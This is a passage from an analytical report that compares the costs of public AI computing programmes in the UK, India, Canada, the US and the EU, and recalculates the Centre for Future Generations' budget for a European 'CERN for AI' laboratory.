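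About 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 people used Isambard-AI in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Universities, companies and public bodies can apply for time, and reviewers judge applications on merit, impact and fit with national priorities (University of Bristol, *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*). Bristol's own researchers have about 5% of the machine.

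### India's subsidised hours

The IndiaAI Mission invites cloud companies to offer GPUs at a competitive hourly price and pays part of the bill for approved users, rather than buying the chips itself. In February 2025, ministers told India's upper house that companies had offered 18,693 GPUs, against a target of 10,000, and that 14,461 were already running in the companies' own data centres (Rajya Sabha, 2025). By March 2026 the total was 38,231, according to the Lokmat Times (2026).

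The Rajya Sabha heard in March 2025 that the average price in the first round was about 115 rupees an hour, and that the government pays up to 40% of it, or 46 rupees, for start-ups, small businesses, academics and public bodies. For a chip rented continuously for five years, the subsidy is at most about 2 million rupees, or $24,000 at 85 rupees to the dollar. The full price, including the users' share, is about 5 million rupees, or $59,000. This price covers the companies' buildings, electricity and technicians.

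The whole mission has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (103.7 billion rupees, or about $1.2 billion), according to NeGD's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*. The budget also covers work other than computing, and the government does not seem to have published what it has spent on subsidies. If users rented all 38,231 GPUs around the clock, the subsidy would take about 15% of the mission's budget each year. The government pays nothing for idle chips, so actual spending is probably much lower.

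### Canada's unbuilt supercomputer

In 2024, Canada announced C$2 billion for domestic AI computing capacity: up to C$700 million for commercial data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing and up to C$300 million to help companies pay for computing (Government of Canada, *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity*, 2024). The main project is a Canadian-owned supercomputer for researchers, government and industry. Applications to build it opened only in April 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026).

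The OECD's database entry on the *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026) puts the programme's budget at C$705 million, with another C$200 million for upgrades to existing machines. Shadow AI Watch (2026), a less authoritative website, gives about C$890 million over seven years to design, build, operate and maintain the system. The C$890 million may include money from Canada's 2025 budget.

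There is no chip count from which to work out a price, but the budget can be used to estimate a number of chips. At C$1.37 to the US dollar, C$890 million would cover buying about 8,800 chips and running them for seven years at Isambard-AI's prices, or about 3,500 at Horizon's.

| Programme | Sum announced | Spent or committed | Accelerators | What the cost includes | Public cost per accelerator, five years |
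|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR plan | $2.6 billion over six years | $135 million in two later awards, plus donated computing | 22,000–27,000 planned at first | Equipment, power, support staff | $25,000–31,000 |
| Horizon | $457 million, plus $40 million a year | Over $400 million | 4,000 | Conventional processors, storage, partner centres, operation | $164,000 |
| Isambard-AI | £225 million, plus £75 million to run | £225 million | 5,448 | Machine, probably its data centre, operation | $67,000 |
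| IndiaAI Mission | 103.7 billion rupees for the whole mission | Unclear | 38,231 available to rent | Up to 40% of a price that covers everything | $24,000 |
| Canada | C$705–890 million for the supercomputer | Unclear | None yet | Design, construction, operation | Not yet known |

### Why the costs differ

Horizon's cost is high partly because its chips are newer. If one Blackwell GPU does the work of 2.5 GH200s, Horizon costs about $66,000 per GH200 equivalent, almost the same as Isambard-AI. Horizon might then be better value for AI work alone, because part of its budget pays for a million conventional processor cores that physicists and engineers need.

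India's price looks low mainly because it is only the users' share, which is at least 60% of the full price, and partly because it averages expensive and cheaper chips. In July 2025, users paid an average of 65 rupees an hour, but 92 for an H100, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). If 92 rupees is 60% of the full price, five years on an H100 would cost about $79,000, roughly a fifth more than a GH200 at Isambard-AI. But rental prices usually fall as chips age, so the real difference may be smaller, or India may even be cheaper.

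Buildings account for less of the cost than chips, but they are easy to count twice or leave out. Horizon rents 32,000 square feet from a data-centre company, and the NSF does not list the rent separately. TACC says Horizon's new site can draw 15 to 20 megawatts. At S&P Global's capital cost for large commercial facilities, a site of that size would cost $375 million to $600 million including chips, so Horizon's $457 million is not unusual for a site with that much power.

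Exchange rates affect the cost per chip less than the year of purchase does, as the low NAIRR figure shows. At the 2024 rate that Curl used, Isambard-AI's £225 million would be worth $297 million instead of $273 million, raising the cost per chip by 9%.

### Many small projects or one large model

Research programmes and frontier training use chips differently. The NAIRR Task Force calculated that its first group of providers could give 50,000 people 1,000 server-hours each. The same machines could instead serve 25,000 people and let 40 teams a year work on problems the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Each team would use 625,000 server-hours, or 2.5 million GPU-hours, as much as 625 ordinary users.

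Small projects can run on separate machines in different cities, but training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over a very fast network, and one faulty part can hold up the rest. In July 2025, India's pool of 34,381 GPUs came from 14 companies, an average of about 2,500 each, so a developer could not simply combine them into a single cluster.

The American plan would also have spread its money widely. It allowed for at least 18 providers and capped each award at $200 million, including $90 million for equipment. At Isambard-AI's prices, $90 million buys about 1,800 GH200s. The task force hoped to start with a machine that could train models with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), but the cap would have made it hard to keep such a machine near the frontier.

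Isambard-AI can do some of both. Its director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, told TechInformed that it could train a "latest-generation" model like GPT in a few weeks. But a four-week run on the whole machine would use 3.7 million GPU-hours and shut out every other user. In early 2025, almost 60 projects shared about 100,000 GPU-hours on the first, much smaller part of the machine, an average of about 1,700 each (University of Bristol, *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*). Start-ups that the government invests in can now receive up to one million GPU-hours, equivalent to about eight days on the whole machine (University of Bristol, *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*).

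Isambard-AI and Horizon are much smaller than the companies' systems. Horizon's site can draw about 1% of the power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### Prices for two joint facilities

The first hypothetical facility has 2,000 chips for safety research on existing models. Researchers would test the models, fine-tune them and study their inner workings. At 80% use, the chips could give 300 projects about 47,000 GPU-hours a year each, roughly equal to five chips running all year.

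Such a facility also needs staff to help researchers use the machine. TACC has more than 200 staff for 3,000 projects and about 40,000 users a year, according to Stanzione's *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (2026). At one staff member for every 15 projects, the facility would need 20 staff to support 300 projects.

The second facility has 100,000 chips in a single cluster for training models, about as many as the European Union plans for one of its AI gigafactories. It employs 300 researchers at $547,000 each. This is the all-in cost used above for treaty inspectors, which assumes doubled salaries. Staff at the first facility cost $350,000 each.

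| | Safety research | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Chips and operation, five years, at Isambard-AI's cost | $134 million | $6.7 billion |
| Additional staff, five years | $35 million | $0.8 billion |
| Total | $169 million | $7.5 billion |
| Yearly equivalent | $34 million | $1.5 billion |
| Total at Horizon's cost per chip | $364 million | $17.3 billion |

The estimate for safety research is the more reliable of the two because the facility would be smaller than Isambard-AI and could use similar equipment. The facility's main constraint would be limited access to models whose weights are not public.

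The training estimate multiplies the cost of a 5,448-chip machine by more than 18. A larger order might bring a discount, but a cluster this large needs a more complex network and at least 100 megawatts of power in one place, and the host might have to pay for new power lines. The price is also for GH200s, which are no longer the newest chips. Even so, $1.5 billion a year is only 3% of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

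For $7.5 billion, governments could instead build 44 of the research facilities. Together these would have 88,000 chips, almost as many as the training cluster, and could support about 13,000 projects a year. The facilities could not train a model that needed all the chips at once.

### What an international host would change

Pooled demand could lower the price. Companies bidding to join the Indian scheme offered an average discount of 42% on market prices. Most of them already had the chips, so a joint facility that ordered new ones from Nvidia would probably get a much smaller discount. A discount of 10% on the training cluster's equipment and construction would save about $500 million.

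Work-share rules could cancel this out. The European Space Agency, for example, awards contracts to companies in its member states roughly in proportion to what each state pays. If similar rules forced a joint facility to use suppliers that charged 10% more, the extra cost would also be about $500 million. National programmes have similar rules. Canada requires Canadian ownership, and reviewers score bidders on their expertise in the Canadian AI ecosystem, according to Lockwood's *Canadian sovereign AI*. An international host would have to meet such demands from many governments.

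International organisations are usually exempt from value-added tax (VAT) and import duties, so they could pay less than a national programme for the same computer. If the £225 million for Isambard-AI included 20% VAT that the university could not reclaim, an exempt buyer would have paid £187.5 million. However, the tax on a national facility goes back to the government that funded it. For an international facility, the exemption mainly stops the host country from collecting tax on other members' contributions.

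Procurement could be slower, since members would have to agree on the tender, the site and who may use the machine. Canada, with only one national government in charge, took 14 months from its first call for interested bidders to its call for applications. Most advanced AI chips are American designs, so the United States could also refuse export licences if it objected to the host or some of the members. The NAIRR plan excluded users from countries under American embargoes or sanctions.

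Members could agree more easily on a research facility than on a training cluster, because they could put several smaller machines in different countries and let researchers apply to all of them through one website. This would require some extra staff at each site but lose little useful computing. A training cluster has to be in one place, so the host country would get most of the construction work and jobs. The other members would probably want more computing time or supply contracts in return.

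## The €20 billion behind Europe's AI gigafactories

The European Union wants companies to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", computing clusters of roughly the size priced above. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced €20 billion for them in February 2025, and the expected total has since risen to €30 billion. The EU has committed €1 billion of that, which member states must match. By early December 2026, nobody had won a contract to build one.

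### How the €20 billion changed meaning

The €20 billion was part of InvestAI, which von der Leyen launched at the Paris AI summit to "mobilise" €200 billion. Mobilised money includes private investment that governments hope to attract, so the total can be far larger than what they spend. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the €20 billion would finance four sites with around 100,000 chips each. That comes to €5 billion per site, or around €50,000 per chip.

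The Commission planned a €20 billion fund in which the EU would take on some of the other investors' risk, but it did not specify how much of the money would be public and how much private. The EU's first contribution would come from money already budgeted for programmes such as Horizon Europe, which funds research. Member states could add money from the EU's regional funds.

By July 2026, the €20 billion had gone from being the whole cost of four sites to the private share of the cost of seven. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU was offering €10 billion of public money for the seven sites and hoping for another €20 billion from private investors. Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* notes that the €10 billion is a maximum. Governments would pay that much only if all seven sites went ahead and received the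 largest possible contribution in both phases.

| Who pays | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, from its budget to 2027 | €1 billion | Committed |
| EU, from its budget for 2028–2034 | Up to €4 billion | Depends on the next budget |
| Member states | At least as much as the EU, or about €5 billion at most | Partly committed |
| Companies and other investors | More than €20 billion | Expected |

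Over the contracts' maximum length of six and a half years, the €30 billion comes to about €4.6 billion a year. The EU would pay its firm €1 billion over five years, or €200 million a year.

### Whether the figures add up

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the seven sites into four medium and three large ones, each built in two phases. The specifications measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would give the same performance.

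| | Medium site | Large site | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capacity, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum capacity, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, second phase (maximum) | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Minimum power for computing, full size | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |

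According to the tender, developing and operating a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. At that cost, seven would come to €28–35 billion, a range that includes the €30 billion total. Dividing €30 billion by 600,000 H100-equivalents gives €50,000 each, the same figure as in 2025.

But the unit has changed from the latest chips, which the Commission's original plan counted, to the H100, which dates from 2022. If a newer chip performs as well as 2.5 H100s, a large site needs only 40,000 of them to meet the minimum. The same computing performance also gets cheaper over time, so a site that spent €5 billion could probably exceed the minimum comfortably, though it would not receive more EU money for doing so.

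The public share may be less than €10 billion, because the EU can pay at most 17% of the capital cost of a site's computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion, a large site would have to spend €5.9 billion on equipment alone, which is more than the tender's estimate for the whole site. If large sites cost €5 billion each and medium ones €4 billion, with equipment making up 80% of the cost of both, the EU would pay a total of about €4 billion. If member states matched this, the public total would be about €8.1 billion.

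The seven sites' combined planned power capacity is about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At the dollar value McNeil gives, €30 billion is about 17 days of the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026.

### Who pays for what

The money goes through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers and gives researchers and companies access to them. The Commission, 37 participating states and three private members sit on its board, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). In January 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) gave the Joint Undertaking the new legal powers it needed to support gigafactories.

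The regulation lets the EU either help to buy the equipment or promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. EuroHPC chose to buy computing time, and it and the participating states will pay in instalments over five years, starting when a site opens. The consortium that builds the site must raise all the construction money first, and it also bears the cost of the building, electricity, maintenance and staff. Public buyers will help with those running costs indirectly, since the operator can include them in its hourly price.

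In draft slides from 2025, EuroHPC JU had proposed that the EU and member states together grant up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment. Two shares of 17% total 34%, which is almost the same. The important change is that companies receive the money years later, after they have borrowed or invested what they need.

Some of the member states' half can come from the EU, because governments can use their allocations from its pandemic recovery fund or regional funds. They had to transfer any recovery money to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026. Some of the EU's half could be money it has already provided, because if an existing AI Factory grows into a gigafactory, the support it has already received counts towards the 17%.

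The biggest uncertainty is the second phase, which accounts for 80% of the EU's planned contribution. The EU has not promised this money, because it would come from the 2028–2034 budget. Without it, the public commitment would cover only the first phase, or 220,000 H100-equivalents instead of 600,000. Operators could still expand with private money if they found enough customers.

### The smaller AI Factories

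The EU already supports public computing centres called AI Factories, which are attached to its supercomputers. There are 19 factories in 16 countries, along with 13 associated centres called antennas. In its presentation to bidders, EuroHPC JU puts the investment in them at €2.6 billion, or about €137 million per factory. The Commission gave a figure of €10 billion in February 2025, which probably includes wider spending on supercomputers.

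JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful machine in the network, has the capacity of about 24,000 H100 chips. The Council considers the best of these centres suitable mainly for developing mid-sized models. The centres offer free support to start-ups and small companies, while a gigafactory would be a commercial business whose customers would include public bodies. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commission expects the gigafactories to more than double the EU's total AI computing capacity.

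### No contracts by December 2026

An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the European Commission. EuroHPC planned to open the formal competition in the last quarter of that year but did not open it until 30 July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November (EuroHPC, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

It has since moved the deadline several times. In October, after receiving no offers, it extended the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November it gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027, because some member states had not finished approving their share of the money (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). At the end of November it extended the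 deadline for large sites again, to 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and start construction that year.

The lack of offers in October is weak evidence of low interest, since companies often submit large bids just before the deadline. The later extensions are more worrying because they suggest that both governments and companies need more time than EuroHPC expected.

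Spain has advanced its bid without securing the money for a full-size site. Its consortium includes the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the start-up Multiverse Computing. The Catalan government has approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres at Móra la Nova, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026). But Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoria europea de IA* (2026) reported in October that Spain and Portugal had committed €200 million for the first phase and that Spain had secured only €50 million for the second. The EU could contribute up to €800 million to a large site's second phase, but only if member states paid at least as much.

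### Whether private investors will join

Governments hope that each euro they spend will attract two from private investors. The 77 early proposals did not commit anyone to invest, and the later switch from grants to purchases made the project riskier for lenders. But a guaranteed public customer helps, because a company can show the contract to its bank. That guarantee is much weaker for the second phase, because the EU has not adopted the budget for it.

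EuroHPC also lets companies from outside the EU take part, including American, British, Japanese and Indian ones. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) describes this as a way to attract capital. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were following Portugal's plans for a site at Sines but worried about bureaucracy, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

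### Whether customers will fill the sites

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has about 4.4 billion chip-hours to sell over five years. If it costs €5 billion to build and run, it must earn an average of €1.14 per chip-hour, before interest and profit. If it sells only half of its hours, it needs €2.28 for each one sold. The $3 an hour assumed earlier for renting an H100 is about €2.63, so a half-empty site could barely cover its costs at that price. If competition and newer chips brought the price down to €1.30, the site would have to sell almost 90% of its hours.

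At €2 an hour, the maximum €2 billion from the EU and member states would buy 23% of a large site's hours, so the operator would have to find other customers for the rest.

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that these customers will probably include the large American cloud companies. The tender lets them reserve capacity and run their own services on it, and those services may be exempt from the rules that keep a gigafactory under European control. The EU might then help to pay for data centres that strengthen the companies it wants to depend on less. Open Future also questions whether European companies and researchers will need this much computing. The subtitle of CEPS's *EU plans for ai (giga)factories* (2025) expresses the same worry by contrasting "sanctuaries of innovation" with "cathedrals in the desert".

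Some supporters share the concern about control. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) recommended in a letter to EuroHPC that it exclude any consortium in which a large non-European cloud company held a dominant position. EuroHPC partly adopted this recommendation. European owners must control the company that leads each consortium, and the operator must screen all users, including those of the American cloud companies. EuroHPC accepts large foreign customers because they can make a site viable in its early years, but it requires bidders to plan how they will win more European customers.

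That reasonably answers the question of who controls the building, but it doesn't show that enough European customers will come. Bidders have to provide letters of intent or contracts from future customers, which will be much better evidence of demand than the 77 early proposals.

### Whether there will be enough power

The two phases make this problem easier. A large site needs at least 150 megawatts at full size but only about 20 to 50 when it opens, so an operator can start before its full grid connection is ready.

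The price of electricity may be a longer-lasting problem. McNeil cites a Commission report that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. A large site constantly using 150 megawatts would pay about €131 million a year at an assumed €100 per megawatt-hour. At half or a third of that price, it would save €66 million to €88 million a year. Over five years, the savings would equal 7% to 9% of the site's €5 billion cost, which is a disadvantage for an EU operator but a much smaller one than unused capacity would be.

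Local opposition could also cause delays. The Móra la Nova site would use as much electricity as 180,000 homes, according to *La gigafactoria d’IA de Móra la Nova consumirà l’electricitat de 180.000 llars* (Alexandre, 2026). Environmental groups and a trade union have started a campaign against the site, mainly because of the power and water it would need.

### Whether the chips will age before opening

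If the winners sign contracts in early 2027 and use the full 18 months for construction, the first sites will open in the second half of 2028, more than three years after von der Leyen's announcement. They could still open with recent chips, because EuroHPC gives more points to bids with the latest technology and companies can wait to buy most of the equipment. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia obtain chips. All three are American, so the sites will depend on the United States for their most important equipment.

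The planned size is becoming outdated faster than the chips are. If OpenAI's compute spending kept tripling each year, as it has recently, it would grow 27-fold in the three years after the announcement. In 2028, a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be useful for research and for running models, but it would be far from the frontier.

Public buyers also risk overpaying. Each bidder has to offer hourly prices for the whole contract, so governments could be paying in 2033 what they agreed in 2027. If market prices halved in that time, the same money could have bought twice as much computing elsewhere. In the second phase, EuroHPC requires the price for a given level of performance to stay the same or fall, but it might still fall more slowly than market prices.

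### What the auditors found and how the Commission defends the plan

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, reviewed earlier AI programmes in May 2024. It found that the EU "has so far had little success in developing Europe’s AI ecosystem", according to Research Professional News' *Audit finds EU has not kept up with other global powers*. heise online's *EU Court of Auditors* reported that the auditors also criticised vague and outdated investment targets and poor monitoring. Their review came before the gigafactory plan, so it does not cover the new sites. But a target that combines public spending with hoped-for private investment is open to the same criticism, because a government can announce €30 billion long before anyone has to spend it. Stan (2026) made a similar point in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, noting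 that only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened.

The Commission's main defence is that doing nothing is also risky. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity". Europe's five largest cloud providers are all American, and the Commission warns that this dependence exposes European data to foreign governments and could interrupt important services. This is a good argument for having some capacity in Europe under European law, but it doesn't show that seven sites is the right number or that public money should go to very large clusters before smaller ones.

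### What the money does not buy

The gigafactories lack most of what makes CERN an institution, although von der Leyen described them as "akin to a CERN for AI". CERN has a scientific mission that its members agree on, and staff to carry it out. The EU and member states would get computing time and technical support from the gigafactories in return for their money. At large sites, 60% of this time would initially come with tools for developing models and 40% would be for ready-made AI services, such as translation or access to existing models. At medium sites, the split would be 50/50.

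The regulation allows the EU to hold a competition and give the winning projects free computing time to develop open frontier models, but it does not provide salaries for a permanent research team. The EU also cannot count on having a whole site for one large training run, because the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide the necessary chips. A public governance body can block a change of owner or a risky foreign customer, but it does not set a research programme.

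The amount of public computing would also be modest at first. The €2 billion that the EU and member states plan to spend in the first phase would pay for about 23,000 H100-equivalents running continuously for five years, at €2 an hour each. That capacity would be slightly less than JUPITER's and would be spread over seven sites.

An international laboratory that rented time at a gigafactory would still have to pay its own staff. The 300 researchers in the training facility priced earlier would cost about $164 million a year.

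## The €31.5 billion estimate for a European CERN for AI

The most detailed public budget for a European "CERN for AI" is €31.5 billion over three years, or €10.5 billion a year, for a laboratory with 3,000 employees. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank then called the International Center for Future Generations, published the estimate in 2024 as a range of €30–35 billion. About four-fifths of the money would pay for chips, networks and buildings. CFG chose the number of chips to make the laboratory competitive with the leading AI companies in 2026, but those companies have since grown faster than CFG assumed.

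### Rebuilding the total

Juijn, Pataki and colleagues give their assumptions in a footnote to *CERN for AI* and their results in a chart. The laboratory would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each containing two B200 AI chips. The table shows a recalculated figure for every item in the footnote.

| Item | Assumptions | Recalculated | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 at €65,000 | €13.00 billion | €13 billion |
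| Network | 28% of the chip price for links within racks, 15% for links between them | €5.59 billion | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | €6.58 billion | €6.5 billion |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, 80% use, overhead factor of 1.25 | €0.86 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.50 billion | €4.5 billion |
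| Other operations | Maintenance, governance and similar costs | €1.00 billion | €1 billion |
| Total | | €31.53 billion | €31.5 billion |

The overhead factor means that for every four units of electricity the computers use, the site uses one more, mainly for cooling. This cancels out the 80% use, so the site would draw 470 megawatts on average, or 12.4 billion kilowatt-hours in three years. At €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, this electricity would cost €0.86 billion. The chart's €1.5 billion would require a price of about €0.12.

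The chart's higher figure for energy almost exactly offsets its lower figure for the network, so both methods give the same total. If the second network mark-up applies to a price that already includes the first, the network costs €6.1 billion and the total rises to €32.1 billion, which is still well within the published range.

### Chips, pay and running costs

Capital costs make up €25.2 billion of the recalculated total, or 80%. Staff account for 14% and energy for less than 3%. Including its share of the network, buildings and electricity, each superchip costs about €130,000 over three years, twice its purchase price.

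| Assumption changed | Total over three years |
|---|---|
| None | €31.5 billion |
| 100,000 superchips | €18.5 billion |
| 400,000 superchips | €57.6 billion |
| Staff at €250,000 a year | €29.3 billion |
| Staff at €1 million a year | €36.0 billion |
| Electricity at €0.20 per kilowatt-hour | €33.1 billion |

Paying very high salaries to a tenth of the staff would raise the estimate only slightly. If 300 of the 3,000 employees cost €3 million a year each, the €31.5 billion total would rise by €2.25 billion.

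The €1 billion for other operations looks low. Energy and other operations together come to about 2.5% of the capital cost per year. Britain's Isambard-AI has a running budget of almost 7% of its construction cost, and the American task force on shared computing allowed up to 20%. At those rates the laboratory would cost €34.7 billion or €44.8 billion, unless many of its 3,000 employees were technicians who kept the machines running.

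The budget also counts the full price of the chips in the first three years, although CFG later estimated their average life at four years. Spreading the cost of the chips and network over four years and the cost of the buildings over 20 lowers the yearly cost from €10.5 billion to €7.1 billion. The yearly cost would be €8.6 billion if the chips lasted three years and €5.5 billion if they lasted six.

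Governments would have to pay for new chips when the old ones wore out. Over seven years, the length of an EU budget, the laboratory would have to buy chips and networks twice, bringing its total cost to €58.6 billion at constant prices, or €8.4 billion a year.

### How far the companies have moved

In 2024, 200,000 superchips was an ambitious number. Juijn and colleagues expected OpenAI and xAI each to have a campus with 100,000 of them in 2025, and Google had ordered 400,000 on top of millions of chips of its own design. The public laboratory could divide its superchips among up to five campuses. Juijn and colleagues thought even 40,000 on one campus would be enough to train models like those the leading companies were then developing.

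With cooling, the laboratory could draw about 588 megawatts at full load. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, more than three times as much. Companies use much of their computing to serve customers, which a research laboratory would not have to do. But even if half of OpenAI's capacity went to customers, the other half would still have been 1.6 times the laboratory's full load.

CFG's estimate of the cost per unit of power has held up better. Its capital cost is equivalent to €43 billion per gigawatt, or about $49 billion at the exchange rate used for the gigafactories. According to KubeDojo's *The Infinite Datacenter*, OpenAI's Stargate programme had reached nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment by September 2025. That is roughly $57 billion per gigawatt. S&P Global's estimate is much lower. The next table applies the S&P Global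 and CFG rates to the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and the minimum it expects in 2027.

| Capacity to match | Power | Capital cost, S&P Global's rate | Capital cost, CFG's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG's laboratory | 0.59 gigawatts | €13–15 billion | €25 billion |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | €42–50 billion | €81 billion |
| OpenAI, 2027 forecast | 10 gigawatts | €219–263 billion | €428 billion |

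Matching ten gigawatts would cost €240 billion to €450 billion over three years, including energy, 3,000 staff and other operations. That is roughly 8 to 14 times the 2024 estimate. Matching only half of that capacity, on the assumption that the rest serves customers, would cost €120 billion to €230 billion.

### Why a budget for parity ages

How quickly a public laboratory would fall behind while waiting for its chips depends on which growth rate continues. The slowest rate in the table comes from forecasts that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, cited in August 2026. The forecasts were for spending of nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to Gaslamp's *Berkeley Agentic AI Summit 2026 takeaways*. They appear to cover capital spending by the largest data-centre builders.

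| Measure of growth | Growth per year | Laboratory's share of the leader's computing after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre builders' capital spending | 1.6-fold | 62% | 38% | 23% |
| OpenAI's power capacity, end of 2025 to end of 2027 | 2.3-fold | 44% | 19% | 8% |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 25% | 6% | 2% |

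Waiting to buy newer chips would not solve this, because the companies can buy them too. Governments could instead order more capacity than the leader has today, as CFG proposed in 2024 when it planned for 2026. But to reach parity after three years, they would have to order between 4 and 64 times the leader's present capacity, depending on how fast that capacity grows, and a budget that uncertain would be hard to defend for long.

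CFG anticipated part of this problem when Reddel and Pataki warned, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, that catching up "will only become more and more expensive the longer the EU waits". This was a reason to start quickly in 2024, but with no laboratory under construction two years later, it now casts doubt on the goal of catching up. OpenAI's compute for 2026 alone costs about 40% more than CFG's laboratory would have cost in three years.

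### What the 2025 blueprint added

CFG described how the laboratory would work in a second report. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, divide its research into four areas:

- foundational research, for example on how a model reaches its answers and how to set provable limits on its behaviour
- scaling, meaning the use of the best methods in large models, and the collection of data to train them
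- applications such as cybersecurity, laboratory robots and the management of power grids
- hardware, including energy-efficient chips and security features that help verify how people use them

At least 25% of spending on compute and staff would go to foundational research, so that quick applications would not crowd it out. Based on CFG's figures, that would be about €7.6 billion over three years.

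Some of the work would follow the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Programme directors would have a lot of freedom in choosing which universities and companies to give grants to. Sensitive work and work that needed a close-knit team would stay in-house.

The blueprint repeats the €30 billion to €35 billion estimate without recalculating it for these functions. The 2024 estimate has no separate item for grants or hardware development, so the laboratory would have to pay for them by employing fewer than 3,000 people or buying fewer chips. The programmes would last five to seven years, which is longer than the three years the budget covers and longer than the average chip lasts. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory would need long-term funding and point to the original CERN, whose members commit for at least seven years.

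### Where the money would come from

Most of the initial funding would have to be committed before the laboratory started hiring and making purchases. It would come from the EU, member governments and private partners such as data-centre companies. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could also contribute as founding members. Later, the laboratory could raise money by having companies pay for particular programmes, licensing its models and renting out spare computing capacity.

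*Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* (Reddel and Pataki, 2024) compares the €31.5 billion with a third of Horizon Europe's seven-year budget. But that budget of €93.5 billion is about €13.4 billion a year, and the laboratory would need almost 80% of that.

Juijn and colleagues consider it unrealistic to fund the laboratory from the existing EU budget, and they expect that creating new sources of EU revenue would take too long. Joint borrowing is possible, since the EU agreed to borrow more than €700 billion during the pandemic, but the laboratory would then have to earn enough to repay the loans.

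If the research failed, the laboratory could rent its chips to companies and universities. At 80% use, it would have to charge about €3.10 an hour for each B200 to recover the cost of the chips, network, buildings and electricity in three years, or €2.35 to recover it in four. Those prices are plausible for new chips, but the laboratory would probably spend a few years on research before admitting failure, and older chips rent for less. Renting would recover some of the money, but it is not a reliable way to repay €25 billion of capital cost.

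### Why CFG kept the sum after DeepSeek

The blueprint came out in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed well at apparently low cost. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor at Cambridge, said DeepSeek was "making a mockery" of the idea that the next advance required a trillion dollars, according to Seed Daily. Science|Business' *Europe must stop chasing US technology hype cycles* argued that DeepSeek cast doubt on the logic of Stargate, and criticised European leaders for answering the American project with large numbers of their own.

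Petropoulos and colleagues saw DeepSeek as an opportunity for Europe. Progress had come to depend less on imitating huge amounts of human writing and more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and on giving models more computing time to answer each question. A newcomer with good ideas therefore had a better chance, though money and computing still mattered. The Centre for Future Generations later added, in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, submitted to the European Commission, that DeepSeek's efficiency had still required "billion-dollar infrastructure investments".

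That is a fair answer to people who thought DeepSeek had built its model for almost nothing, but a weaker defence of €31.5 billion. If a few billion dollars' worth of computing was enough for DeepSeek to come close to the leaders, a European laboratory might have done the same with a fraction of CFG's 200,000 superchips. But the leading companies could also use DeepSeek's methods, with far more computing, so cheaper training makes it easier to reach a given level of ability but not to keep up with the leaders.

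### What the €100 billion proposals would buy

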